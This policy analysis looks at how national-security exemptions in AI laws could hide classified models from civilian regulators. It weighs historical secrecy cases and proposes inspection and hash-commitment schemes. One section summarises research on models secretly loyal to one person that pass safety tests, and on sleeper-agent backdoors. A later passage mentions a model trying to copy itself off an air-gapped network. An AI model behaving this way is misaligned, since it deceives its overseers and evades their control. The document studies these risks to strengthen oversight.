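The table assumes that one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. That is roughly what an Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, achieves at 40% of its peak speed. Training a base model at California's threshold of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days. The table also assumes that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent.

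| Training run | Operations | Chips for 100 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model at California's threshold | 10^26 | 29,000 | $140 million |
| Derivative using 1% of that | 10^24 | 290 | $1.4 million |
| Base model ten times larger | 10^27 | 290,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Derivative using 1% of the larger run | 10^25 | 2,900 | $14 million |

If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, 29,000 chips draw about 40 megawatts, as much as roughly 30,000 American homes. A secret site of that size would need a power connection, a supplier willing to sell the chips, and builders. But 290 chips fit into about 36 servers. An agency may already own that many, and their electricity use wouldn't stand out.

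A developer could also train the base model in a publicly known data centre, because outsiders can't tell from the building or its electricity bill which model the chips are training. If the developer had 500,000 chips, the run would take about 6% of them for more than three months, and its other research teams would probably ask why they couldn't use them. The derivative would take 0.06% of the chips, which may be fewer than the company has out for repair on a normal day.

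These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. At 10^15 useful operations per second, which newer chips can approach or exceed, a base model at California's threshold needs only about 12,000 chips for 100 days, and its derivative about 120. A longer run needs fewer chips at a time. But the figures leave out failed runs, preliminary experiments and the chips needed to serve the finished model to users. The 1% is only an illustration, since removing a model's refusals can take far less and teaching it difficult new skills can take much more.

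An overseer who could count a developer's chips and compare them with its declared training runs would have a fair chance of noticing a hidden base model, but almost no chance of noticing a small derivative. To find a derivative, the overseer would have to rely on staff, internal records or a list of who holds copies of the base model's weights. However, the overseer may already know about the base model from which the derivative was made.

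### A few people keep a project from their colleagues

A handful of executives and engineers at a developer could run a project that the rest of the company believes to be classified government work. Or one office in an agency could run such a project without telling the agency's leaders.

No exemption permits keeping a model from civilian overseers. A company's managers can't classify anything, an ordinary agency office can't create a special access programme, and the rules forbid classifying information to conceal lawbreaking. But at a company with real classified contracts, "you have no need to know" is often a true and proper answer, so a colleague who hears it may stop asking. Uncleared directors may not ask at all, since the board may have formally excluded them from such work.

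The group would need someone who can assign chips and someone with access to the weights. Outside the group, the people who run the computers would see a large job and the finance department would see its cost, but neither would necessarily know what it was for.

Real classified work has a government contract and an official responsible for it, so a cleared director or the company's security officer can ask the agency to confirm that the project exists. If nobody in government will vouch for a project with strict secrecy rules, something is wrong. An inspector general can make similar checks inside an agency. These checks are much weaker if the agency's head belongs to the group, because some agency heads can block an inspector general's investigation.

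Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, why such a small group could be dangerous. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, and the plan can fail if enough of these helpers refuse. AI systems that could do the helpers' work would remove that check.

The report is partly about exclusive access to AI models. The head of an AI project might have a model months ahead of anyone else's, or a version without safeguards, and could use much of the company's computing power to run many copies. The copies could plan strategy, hack and design weapons, and few people would know what they were doing.

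It also warns of secret loyalties. Someone could train a model to behave normally in tests while serving one person's interests, and the government might then buy it for the army. If AI systems later did most of the work of training their successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them.

The argument assumes AI systems that can replace large numbers of skilled people, and the report describes what could happen, not what has happened. There is some experimental support for the part about hidden behaviour. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Acharya and Delaney, mentions that researchers built "sleeper agent" models in 2024 that passed safety tests and misbehaved only under specific conditions. The researchers trained this behaviour in on purpose, so the experiment shows that tests can miss it, not that any developer has trained a model this way.

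Classification would make a secret loyalty harder to find, because fewer people may test a military version than a public one. The Pentagon's use of several developers' models reduces the danger somewhat, since a loyalty built into one company's model wouldn't automatically give anyone control of the others.

### Why these plans might fail

Security agencies vet a company at length before clearing it, and government inspectors visit it afterwards. A company that invented a classified project would risk its clearance and all its government work. This is a strong reason to doubt that a company could deceive both its regulator and its government customer for long. But the inspectors check whether a company protects secrets, not whether California received a report. If the agency itself wants the secrecy, the inspectors will help maintain it.

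Another objection is that too many people would have to know about the model for it to stay secret. This objection is also much stronger for a base model, which needs a large team, than for a derivative, which a small team could train. Even fewer people may need to know as AI does more of the research. Acharya and Delaney wrote in August 2025 that AI systems could soon handle a substantial part of AI development by themselves.

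A developer that spends $140 million or more on a base model will also normally want to sell it, and having customers makes the model visible. But Acharya and Delaney argue that commercial incentives can favour secrecy too, because the owner of a model that speeds up AI research may gain more by using it than by selling it to competitors. Their main example was a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release for months, though it had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They expected the gap between internal and public models to grow, and thought some important models might never be released.

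The article warns that spies could steal these internal models, or that unreliable or sabotaged models could corrupt the next generation. It calls for the government to require more transparency about internal models and to test them earlier. The article is about commercial secrecy, not exemptions, but it also describes the hidden models as America's greatest technological advantage, and an official who agreed could use that as a reason to classify one.

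A company that wants to sell its model can still make a secret derivative, because it can sell the base model to the public and the derivative to the agency.

Outsiders can also learn of a company's internal models by accident, without any report from the company. Acharya and Delaney write that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting office, mistakenly leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models.

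### Project SHAMROCK

From August 1945, three American telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of international telegrams. The Army first ran the project, called SHAMROCK, and the NSA took over after its founding in 1952. RCA Global and ITT World Communications handed over nearly all their international traffic, and Western Union International handed over part of its own.

The companies' lawyers had warned that this would be illegal in peacetime. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured the companies that they would face no criminal liability or public exposure, at least while the Truman administration lasted. He admitted that he couldn't bind his successors. He also said that Congress would consider a law to permit the practice, but nobody introduced one. His successor repeated the assurance in 1949. The Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies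 for the Senate in 1975 and 1976, found no evidence that the companies ever sought another assurance after that.

At first the government looked only for the telegrams of foreign targets. In the 1960s two of the companies began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search for people by name, including Americans on its watch lists. The NSA didn't tell the companies about this, and they didn't ask. Near the end of the project, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month.

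Only three NSA officials had substantial knowledge of SHAMROCK, and the companies had decided at the start to keep no documents. The NSA ended the project in May 1975, the month the Church Committee found references to it in another inquiry's papers. In July, the agency said the subject was so sensitive that it would brief only the committee's two leading members. It gave its first detailed account in September, after newspapers had published parts of the story. Senator Frank Church read the committee's report aloud in public that November, although the NSA objected and three members had voted against releasing it. The NSA had told the committee that it had checked all its documents, but in March 1976 it "discovered" another file on the project, which a lower-level employee had been keeping.

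Nobody prosecuted the companies. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get court orders for much of its surveillance inside the United States.

SHAMROCK closely resembles an agency ordering a secret model. The government needed only a few cooperative companies and some spoken assurances to keep it going for 30 years. This is strong evidence that a secret involving several large companies does not necessarily leak soon.

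The NSA's watch lists are more like the case of a few insiders. The interagency board that set the NSA's tasks never formally approved including Americans on the lists. According to the Church Committee, asking for approval would have revealed the practice to more people than the NSA wanted. When the lists became relevant to a criminal case in 1973, the government moved to dismiss the case rather than reveal them.

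An earlier presidential commission had also wrongly concluded that the CIA hadn't tried to gather intelligence on Americans through related monitoring of phone calls. The Church Committee then obtained an internal CIA memo showing that the agency had received Americans' names for that purpose. An overseer of classified AI could be misled in the same way if it relied on briefings and never saw the documents.

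### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, according to Swissinfo. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly took it over in 1970 and had the encryption in some of its machines weakened so that they could break it. Germany withdrew in 1993. Journalists revealed the operation in February 2020, and a Swiss parliamentary committee published its findings that November.

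The Swiss government was badly informed about Crypto AG, a company on its territory. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the committee's summary, explains that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned the company. The service used this knowledge to read other countries' messages. Within the service, only the successive heads and at most two other employees knew.

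Federal police investigated Crypto AG's ownership in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without an answer, because the intelligence service didn't share what it knew. The parliamentary committee studied cryptology in 2007 and 2009, and nobody told it about the company. The service's director learned more of the story in 2017 but declined to accept a note on possible next steps. In August 2019 his successor told the defence minister, whose predecessors had not known.

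The committee concluded that the cooperation with the CIA had been legal but that the service should have told ministers. The government responded mainly by suspending general export licences for the companies that had taken over Crypto AG's business and authorising a criminal investigation of past exports. The committee thought both the suspension and the complaint behind the investigation had a poor legal basis.

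Crypto AG is the best precedent for a secret loyalty, because customers bought a product that worked normally but also served someone else. It also shows that a very small group in an agency can keep ministers and a parliamentary overseer uninformed for decades, even when police are investigating the same company.

Swiss agencies apparently never received Crypto AG's weak machines. The committee attributed this partly to the agencies' ability to inspect the devices they bought and influence the design. Foreign customers who trusted the product and couldn't examine it did much worse. Sometime between 2002 and 2008, it became clear that another Swiss manufacturer had sold the government insecure equipment, and the defence ministry fixed the problem.

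### Room 641A

In the early 2000s, equipment in an AT&T building in San Francisco copied internet traffic and sent it to Room 641A, a locked room that the NSA controlled. Mark Klein, a technician who had worked in the building, had recently retired when he read a newspaper report about NSA surveillance in late 2005. Cohn recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that Klein rang the doorbell of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, on 20 January 2006. According to EFF, he had more than a hundred pages of AT&T's wiring diagrams and tables.

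EFF sued AT&T eleven days later in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The government argued that the case would expose state secrets, but the trial judge refused to dismiss it. Customers filed more than 50 other lawsuits against phone companies. While AT&T and the government were appealing, Congress passed a law in July 2008 that protected the companies retroactively. It allowed the Attorney General to have a lawsuit dismissed by secretly certifying to the court that the surveillance hadn't happened, was legal or had the President's authorisation. He did so that September. A judge dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of other cases in June 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the matter in October 2012, as EFF explains.

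EFF also sued the NSA itself. Courts dismissed that case too, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it on 13 June 2022, according to RCFP's *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2022). EFF complained that the courts had treated the surveillance as too secret to challenge, even though people all over the world knew about it.

Klein exposed the room within a few years because the equipment was physical and he had seen the wiring plans. He didn't need to know what the NSA did inside. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer who had no clearance for a project could notice an unexplained copy of a model's weights. But Klein's evidence had little effect on AT&T's liability, since Congress changed the law before the courts could decide whether the company had broken it.

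### What is different about AI

The telegraph companies had to rely on a minister's promise, and the phone companies needed Congress to protect them afterwards. An AI developer may have legal protection from the start. If a federal contract does conflict with SB 53, section 5(d) makes the developer's silence lawful, so no one involved has to think they are breaking the law. That could make people more willing to cooperate and less likely to blow the whistle.

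A derivative model also leaves less physical evidence than a locked room full of cables. It is a set of files that looks much like any other version of the model, so a technician who saw it might not realise it was unusual.

Other differences help overseers. SHAMROCK's telegrams were by-products of the companies' normal business, while engineers have to train, install and update a model. A model can also make mistakes that outsiders notice. Civilian overseers can study the public base model to get a rough idea of what a secret derivative might be able to do.

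Delays in exposure matter more for AI because a frontier model can be out of date in a year or two. Even if someone exposed a hidden model as quickly as Klein exposed Room 641A, the agency might already have replaced it, and any harm might already have happened.

These precedents are a biased sample because they include only secrets that came out. They show that such secrets can last for decades, but not how often governments keep them or how many never come out.

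### Has anyone hidden an AI model from a regulator?

There is no publicly documented case of a developer or agency using a national-security exemption to hide an AI model's existence from a civilian regulator. The closest cases are from 2026, when the US government restricted who could use or test certain models, but those models were publicly known.

On 12 June Anthropic suspended access to two of its strongest models after the US Commerce Department issued an order on national-security grounds, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later OpenAI limited a new model to customers the administration had approved.

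The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, while some early testers such as Cisco kept an older preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to AFP (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, until the US had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld a model called Mythos 5.1 from the institute, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A US official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The institute had typically tested models before their public release (Kelly,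 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October the administration dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The official's reason is sensible, because a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous after its owner's country has fixed them. The British institute also isn't a regulator and tests models with the developers' consent, so it had no legal right to the access it lost. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act either. But the episode shows that a government can keep a model from a foreign civilian tester by informally asking the developer, without using any exemption in an AI law.

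The rules behind such requests are also secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether the August framework for government reviews stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework's text on 7 August and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

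On 30 October the government told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited the exemption for classified information as one ground for withholding the framework. At least part of the text therefore seems to be classified, although Executive Order 14409 required classification only for the benchmarking process.

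The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has hidden a model. The main AI laws have been enforceable for less than a year or aren't in force yet. Developers don't have to tell anyone when they rely on an exemption, and people who know about a classified model can't lawfully talk about it in public. The historical cases took between a few years and half a century to become public, so a model hidden this year could easily still be secret.

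AI companies leak a lot, and journalists have obtained hundreds of pages of their military contracts and interviewed their staff about unreleased models. None of this has revealed a large base model built only for a government. That absence is slightly better evidence about base models than about derivatives, because a secret derivative would be much easier to miss.

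## Ways to inspect exempt work without exposing secrets

Civilian overseers can't check an exempt model unless someone outside the military and intelligence agencies learns something about it. The agencies have reasons to resist this, and some are hard to rebut.

### The security case against civilian access

Giving a regulator access to secrets adds people who could leak, sell or lose them, and computers that a foreign intelligence service could attack. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A regulator that collected the test results of every classified model would be a similarly attractive target.

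The risk of leaks is a strong argument against storing classified results in the regulator's office, but a weaker one against letting an inspector read them. The inspector can read them at a secure site and take away only a short written finding. At least in a large programme, giving a few more people access adds less risk than storing the results on more computers. People who already have clearance can also leak secrets, as Edward Snowden did while working as an NSA contractor. Two inspectors add little risk to a programme that 500 people know about, but a good deal to one that ten people know about.

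Adversaries can also learn from disclosures that look harmless. If a regulator reported that the number of exempt models had risen from two to nine in a year, a foreign service would know that something had changed. If the service learned which public model a secret derivative came from, it could practise against the public one. The regulator can delay its figures or not publish them. But it needs to know the base model, which is the best guide to what the derivative can do, so it can at most offer to restrict that fact to a couple of named officials.

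Many regulators have nowhere to keep classified papers, and getting security clearances for staff and building a secure room can take a year or more. They could borrow a room from the agency or the developer, but the owner would then know what the inspector had read. Generals may also worry that a civilian office will delay a tool that troops need. Requiring notice to the regulator, but not its approval, avoids most of that delay.

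These answers don't work for every programme. A covert tool known to a dozen people might become useless if its target learned of it. US law already allows a few military programmes to be reported only to a handful of senior members of Congress, and an AI law could make a similar exception without extending it to every government contract.

### Paragraph 14 and nuclear submarines

Arms control has involved the same conflict between inspection and secrecy for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that their nuclear material is not diverted into bombs. The treaty bars these countries from making nuclear explosives but not from using nuclear material for other military purposes, such as powering submarines.

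Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. The state must tell the IAEA about the activity and make clear that the material won't go into weapons and that the use doesn't break an earlier promise. The two then agree on when safeguards stop and resume. Meanwhile, the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material and of any exports.

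The state can withhold everything classified about the military activity. The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement's timing, reporting and similar terms, but it has no say over the activity itself. Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, explains that an early draft required approval from the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of selected member states. The negotiators dropped this requirement, partly because they didn't want a country to block an arrangement just because it disliked submarines.

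The protection against abuse is fairly weak. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use, and a shortfall would show then, but a submarine can keep its fuel for 30 years, so a shortfall could go undetected for that long. Another paragraph lets the Board report a state to the UN if the IAEA can't verify that nobody has diverted material, but the state could argue that the paragraph covers only material under safeguards.

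No state had ever made a paragraph 14 arrangement when Mayhew wrote. Australia, now the main test, announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines from Britain and the United States under the AUKUS pact. According to the IAEA director general's report *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Australia has already given the agency early design information on the planned facilities, and inspectors have visited a naval base and taken environmental samples. The two sides were negotiating what the IAEA could verify, without seeing classified information, before the fuel becomes exempt. The FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), a British speech to the Board, shows that they still had no agreement in September 2026.

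Brazil, which is building its own submarine, is negotiating under a similar clause. The IAEA (2024) says it offered Brazil a set of checks "customized to protect sensitive information". South Korea began the process this autumn (*IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, The Korea Times, 2026). China objected in November, saying that the Board and all member states should decide South Korea's case, while the United States said the IAEA had the authority to negotiate the arrangement (*US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, Alaska Native News, 2026).

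Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, calls paragraph 14 a loophole. He expects the three countries' programmes to put thousands of kilograms of enriched uranium outside safeguards, while the IAEA considers 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium enough for one bomb. He doesn't propose closing the loophole, but suggests that in Australia's case inspectors measure the fuel before the supplier seals it into the reactor, put tamper-evident seals on the reactor compartment, and check those seals when the submarine is in port. They wouldn't need to know the submarine's speed, depth or noise. He puts question marks after many of these measures, which seems right given how little the governments have agreed on.

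The AI exemptions require much less than paragraph 14 does. A company that relies on the EU AI Act's military exclusion or on section 5(d) of California's SB 53 doesn't have to tell the regulator that an exempt model exists. The AUKUS governments resist discussing their submarines before the whole Board, but even they defend talking to the inspectors confidentially rather than telling them nothing.

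An important limit of the nuclear comparison is that an agency can copy a model's weights in minutes without leaving any sign on the original. Uranium can only be in one place, so inspectors can weigh it, seal it, and do a final count when exempt material comes back. A final count of exempt models could not prove that there were no other copies.

### The national security exclusion in the US Additional Protocol

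In the 1990s the IAEA drafted an Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors more information and access to more places. The United States, which already had nuclear weapons, didn't have to accept the protocol but did so in 2009 to set an example for others. The American version covers civilian nuclear work and excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance" and to related places and information.

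The government can use this exclusion without giving the IAEA or other countries a reason, according to *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper by Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009). The exclusion protects everything under the Department of Defense, including contractors' sites. The United States' older agreement with the IAEA had the same kind of exclusion, according to the State Department's article-by-article analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

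The government can also choose managed access, which lets inspectors in under agreed limits so that they can verify a fact without exposing secrets. The United States keeps the right to decide when and where to use it, according to NTI (2021), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear threats. The U.S. Code requires American officials to stay with the inspectors at all times, and another section, *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*, bars giving them classified information. The inspectors also can't sample air or water over a wide area unless the President has determined, among other things, that this won't expose national-security work (U.S. Code).

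The IAEA can do nothing about an abuse of this exclusion, but American officials face some checks at home. A Pentagon programme manager who wants to keep inspectors out of a contractor's site must justify this in writing to a treaty office. The U.S. Code requires the President to notify Congress, with reasons, 60 days before adding a site to the American declaration or removing one. Congress won't necessarily learn about a site that was never declared.

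Uribe and colleagues think the United States set a good example by accepting the full protocol voluntarily. That is fair for a country known to have nuclear weapons, since inspectors aren't trying to find out whether it has any. The exclusion is a poor model for AI, where a regulator may be trying to find out whether a developer has a dangerous model. But the AI exemptions in California and the EU lack even the exclusion's domestic checks, since they don't require anyone to write down a reason or send a list to a legislature.

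### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for inspecting a secret site. Members declare their chemical weapons, the factories that made them, and industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on the other's territory, including a military base. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, for instance because they consider the request frivolous.

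The inspected state can then protect anything unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers from desks, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask the inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for particular banned chemicals or their traces. The inspectors' instruments can run in a "blinded" mode that compares a sample with a database of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so the inspectors would not learn about a secret rocket fuel.

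A state that keeps inspectors out of a room must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the room isn't used for anything prohibited. This duty is the main protection against abuse, because the state can't simply cite national security instead. But inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in the country before they enter the site, which gives the state time to hide things.

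The treaty works less well in practice than on paper. In its first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. A 1998 American law also lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty doesn't allow such refusals. Routine inspections verified the destruction of members' declared stockpiles, but inspectors can't count undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but in 2017 investigators working for the UN and the treaty organisation found that the Syrian government had used sarin that April.

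The blinded instrument is the most useful idea for AI. An inspector could run a fixed set of tests on a classified model and see only whether it passed or failed each one, not the agency's data or the model's answers. But nobody has a test for whether a model would deceive its operators that is as reliable as a chemist's test for a known molecule.

### Declaring that an exempt model exists

The least intrusive option for AI is a short confidential notice. Within 30 days of starting work on an exempt model, the developer would send the regulator a serial number and identify the base model, the exemption it relies on, and an official who can confirm that the government work is real. Two named people at the regulator would read the notice and learn that the model exists and roughly what it might be able to do, but not what it is for. The agency could keep its own name out of the notice by using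 a central contact office.

This extends paragraph 14 to AI and is not an existing proposal, although researchers have made similar ones. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how their internal models relate to their public ones, but their paper isn't about classified work. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes requiring companies to notify the government before starting a frontier training run. This notice would reveal a large secret base model, but probably not a derivative that took 1% as much computing power.

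The security agencies would presumably oppose the notice, with some reason, because a list of secret models is itself worth stealing. The civil-liberties groups that criticised the AI Act's exclusion might find the notice too weak, because it doesn't show that an exemption is necessary.

A dishonest developer can leave a model off the list, but even an incomplete list gives insiders something to check. At present, a cleared engineer who is uneasy about a secret project may have no way to know whether anyone outside the project is aware of it. With a list, she could ask an inspector general whether the project had a serial number. If it had none, she would have strong evidence that something was wrong.

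Once an official classifies the model's existence, a state could get this notice only with the agency's permission or under a federal law.

### Cleared inspectors in a civilian agency

A civilian regulator could also employ a few inspectors with clearances, who would visit the developer, read the secret records and test the model. Their uncleared colleagues would receive only a conclusion, such as "the developer tested this model as its safety framework requires".

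The United States already uses civilian inspectors to oversee classified nuclear fuel work. Two private plants, in Erwin, Tennessee, and Lynchburg, Virginia, make the fuel for the Navy's reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency, licenses both plants, grants its own security clearances and keeps inspectors on site. The inspectors check whether the plants are safe, but they don't review what the Navy does with its submarines. A civilian AI regulator could likewise check whether classified AI work is safe without reviewing how the military uses it.

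The inspection at Erwin worked, but the secrecy around it went much further than protecting the fuel design required. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the plant and could have started a nuclear chain reaction, which might have killed a worker. The inspectors knew, but a 2004 policy kept most documents about the plant from the public, and people living nearby learned of the leak only in 2007, from the commission's annual report to Congress.

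Rauf wants security-cleared IAEA inspectors to examine submarines in groups of three, with each inspector of a different nationality, so that no single country controls what they find. An AI regulator could similarly send people from different offices. The on-site evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft could do this work if the law let them see classified models, and so could the independent evaluators that Vinh Nguyen wants Congress to fund. The Trump administration prefers to leave the testing to the security agencies.

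An agency that controls clearances can choose its own inspectors by approving some and delaying others. INFCIRC/153 has a partial remedy. A state can object to individual inspectors, but if its repeated refusals impede inspections, the IAEA's director general refers the matter to the Board. A law could likewise require an agency to report every refusal to Congress, or it could let the regulator clear its own staff, as the nuclear commission does. The agency would still decide what the inspectors needed to know, unless the law specified that too. Good inspectors would also be hard to find because developers pay much more than governments for the same skills.

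### An exemption certificate that expires

An exemption can currently last indefinitely without anyone taking responsibility for it. A law could make an exemption valid only if a senior official signed a certificate for the particular model. The certificate would state which duties it lifted and why, and would expire after a year. A legislative committee would receive it within 30 days, and the regulator would receive a version without the reasons.

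Britain already has something similar in data-protection law. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, a minister can certify that national security requires an exemption from certain privacy rules. The minister sends a copy of the certificate to the Information Commissioner, the civilian regulator, who publishes a record of it with the minister's name and the date. The record also includes the certificate's text unless the minister decides that publishing it would be harmful. Anyone directly affected by the certificate can challenge it before a tribunal. The annual expiry has a precedent in American securities law, which applies it to directives that let a listed company disguise secret spending in its books.

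Combining these rules into a certificate for AI models would again extend existing law, and no legislature appears to have considered it. Agencies could reasonably object to the paperwork of certifying every minor update, so a certificate should cover a model and its routine revisions. A company might welcome the certificate because it would no longer have to guess whether a contract conflicts with state law.

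The weakness is that officials may sign whatever is put in front of them. A busy deputy secretary could renew 40 certificates in an afternoon. But officials who sign will find it harder to deny knowledge later. A company that wants to hide a bad test result behind a contract would first need a senior official to sign a certificate, and a few insiders running an unauthorised project could not get a genuine one without involving someone who could sign.

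### Exempting the use while keeping the developer's safety duties

Lawmakers could also narrow the exemption to cover only what the agency does with the model, such as its targets, prompts and results. The developer would still have to test the model, protect the weights from theft and report serious accidents. The regulator would learn how the developer manages the model's dangers without learning how the agency uses it. The literal text of the EU AI Act comes close to this, since its military exclusion mentions systems but not models.

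Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, describes duties that could apply to exempt work. A developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its system doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then question the model extensively, look at some of its inner workings, and order all the relevant developers to fix the problem.

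This definition is much better for secret models than California's, which mostly requires deaths or enormous damage. It would cover a model's attempt to copy itself off an air-gapped network, because the developer had presumably argued that the model wouldn't do that. Ortega's proposal covers only publicly deployed systems, though he notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal models too. Applying it to a model that only an intelligence agency uses would extend it further, and the report would have to go to someone with a clearance.

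A developer can't report an accident that it can't see, and Anthropic was in this situation with Claude Gov. The agency using the model would need its own duty to report failures to the developer or the regulator, but agencies don't usually like to disclose them to outsiders. Some safety reports would also reveal how the customer wants to use the model, for example if they describe a test of whether it can disable a particular radar.

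### Sealed records that a later inquiry can check

Sometimes nobody outside an agency should see a record for years. A cryptographic commitment lets a later inquiry check that nobody has altered the record in the meantime.

It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash. To commit to a record *m*, the developer picks a long random number *r* and gives the regulator

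*c* = H(*r*, *m*),

the hash of the two together. The regulator can't work out the record from *c*. The random number is there because some records are easy to guess. Without it, anyone holding the hash could try "the model passed" and "the model failed" and see which one matched.

Ten years later, a judge or a committee obtains *r* and *m*, recalculates the hash and compares it with *c*. If they match, the record is the one the developer had at the time. To cheat, the developer would have needed two different records with the same hash. With a common function such as SHA-256, finding such a pair takes about 2^128 (3 × 10^38) attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

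The method also works for large archives. A developer can hash each record, hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until one hash is left for the whole archive. The developer can later prove that one record out of a million was in the archive while keeping the others secret. It does this by showing that record and about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is roughly a million.

Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed this kind of scheme for nuclear disarmament in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). A state would commit to a full account of its nuclear programme at the start and reveal it a piece at a time as trust grew. Applying the scheme to the safety records of exempt AI models extends their idea.

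Belfield discusses a related proposal by the AI researcher Yonadav Shavit, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that nobody declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation, so in principle even a classified data centre could take part. Like other checks on chips, this method would probably miss a small derivative model.

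A commitment proves that a record existed when the commitment was made, but not that the record is true or complete. A developer can commit to a false test report or avoid writing a damaging one, just as the companies in Project SHAMROCK kept no documents. The law would therefore have to specify which records a developer must create. It should also require a second copy of the random number to be stored somewhere safe, because no one can check the record against the commitment if the developer loses the number or claims to have lost it.

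### One classified derivative, from contract to inspection

Suppose Congress passes a law that requires exemption certificates and gives a civilian regulator a few inspectors with security clearances. On 1 March an intelligence agency hires a developer to adapt its base model to find flaws in foreign military software.

On 15 March the agency's deputy director signs a certificate for one year. It lifts the duty to publish a transparency report, and nothing else. The developer still has to follow its safety framework, protect the weights and report accidents, though its reports on this model go to the cleared inspectors. The intelligence committees receive the full certificate by mid-April. Different people see different parts of the file:

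| Item | Public | Two officials at the regulator | Intelligence committees | Cleared inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of certificates | A year late | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base model, signer and expiry date | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency and purpose | No | No | Yes | As far as the inspection requires |
| Safety test records | No | One hash for the whole set | On request | A random sample |
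| Model weights | No | No | No | Whether the hash matches |

Training ends in June. The developer's framework requires 200 safety tests on any new version, and the developer's cleared staff run them. The staff give the regulator one hash that commits the developer to all 200 test records. They also record a hash of the finished weights before delivering them to the agency on 1 July.

In October two inspectors visit the developer's secure room, where the developer has covered the screens that show the agency's data. The inspectors read 30 of the 200 records, chosen at random, and check each against the hash from June. They leave the other 170 unread. If the developer had faked 20 of the records in a way that an expert would recognise, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time, compared with about 66% for a sample of ten.

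The inspectors then visit the agency. An official there calculates the hash of the weights on the classified network, and the inspectors see only whether it matches the developer's. If the hashes differ, the agency may have trained the model further, perhaps for good reasons, but the developer's tests no longer describe the model in use. The inspectors then ask the agency to repeat the tests or explain the change to the intelligence committees.

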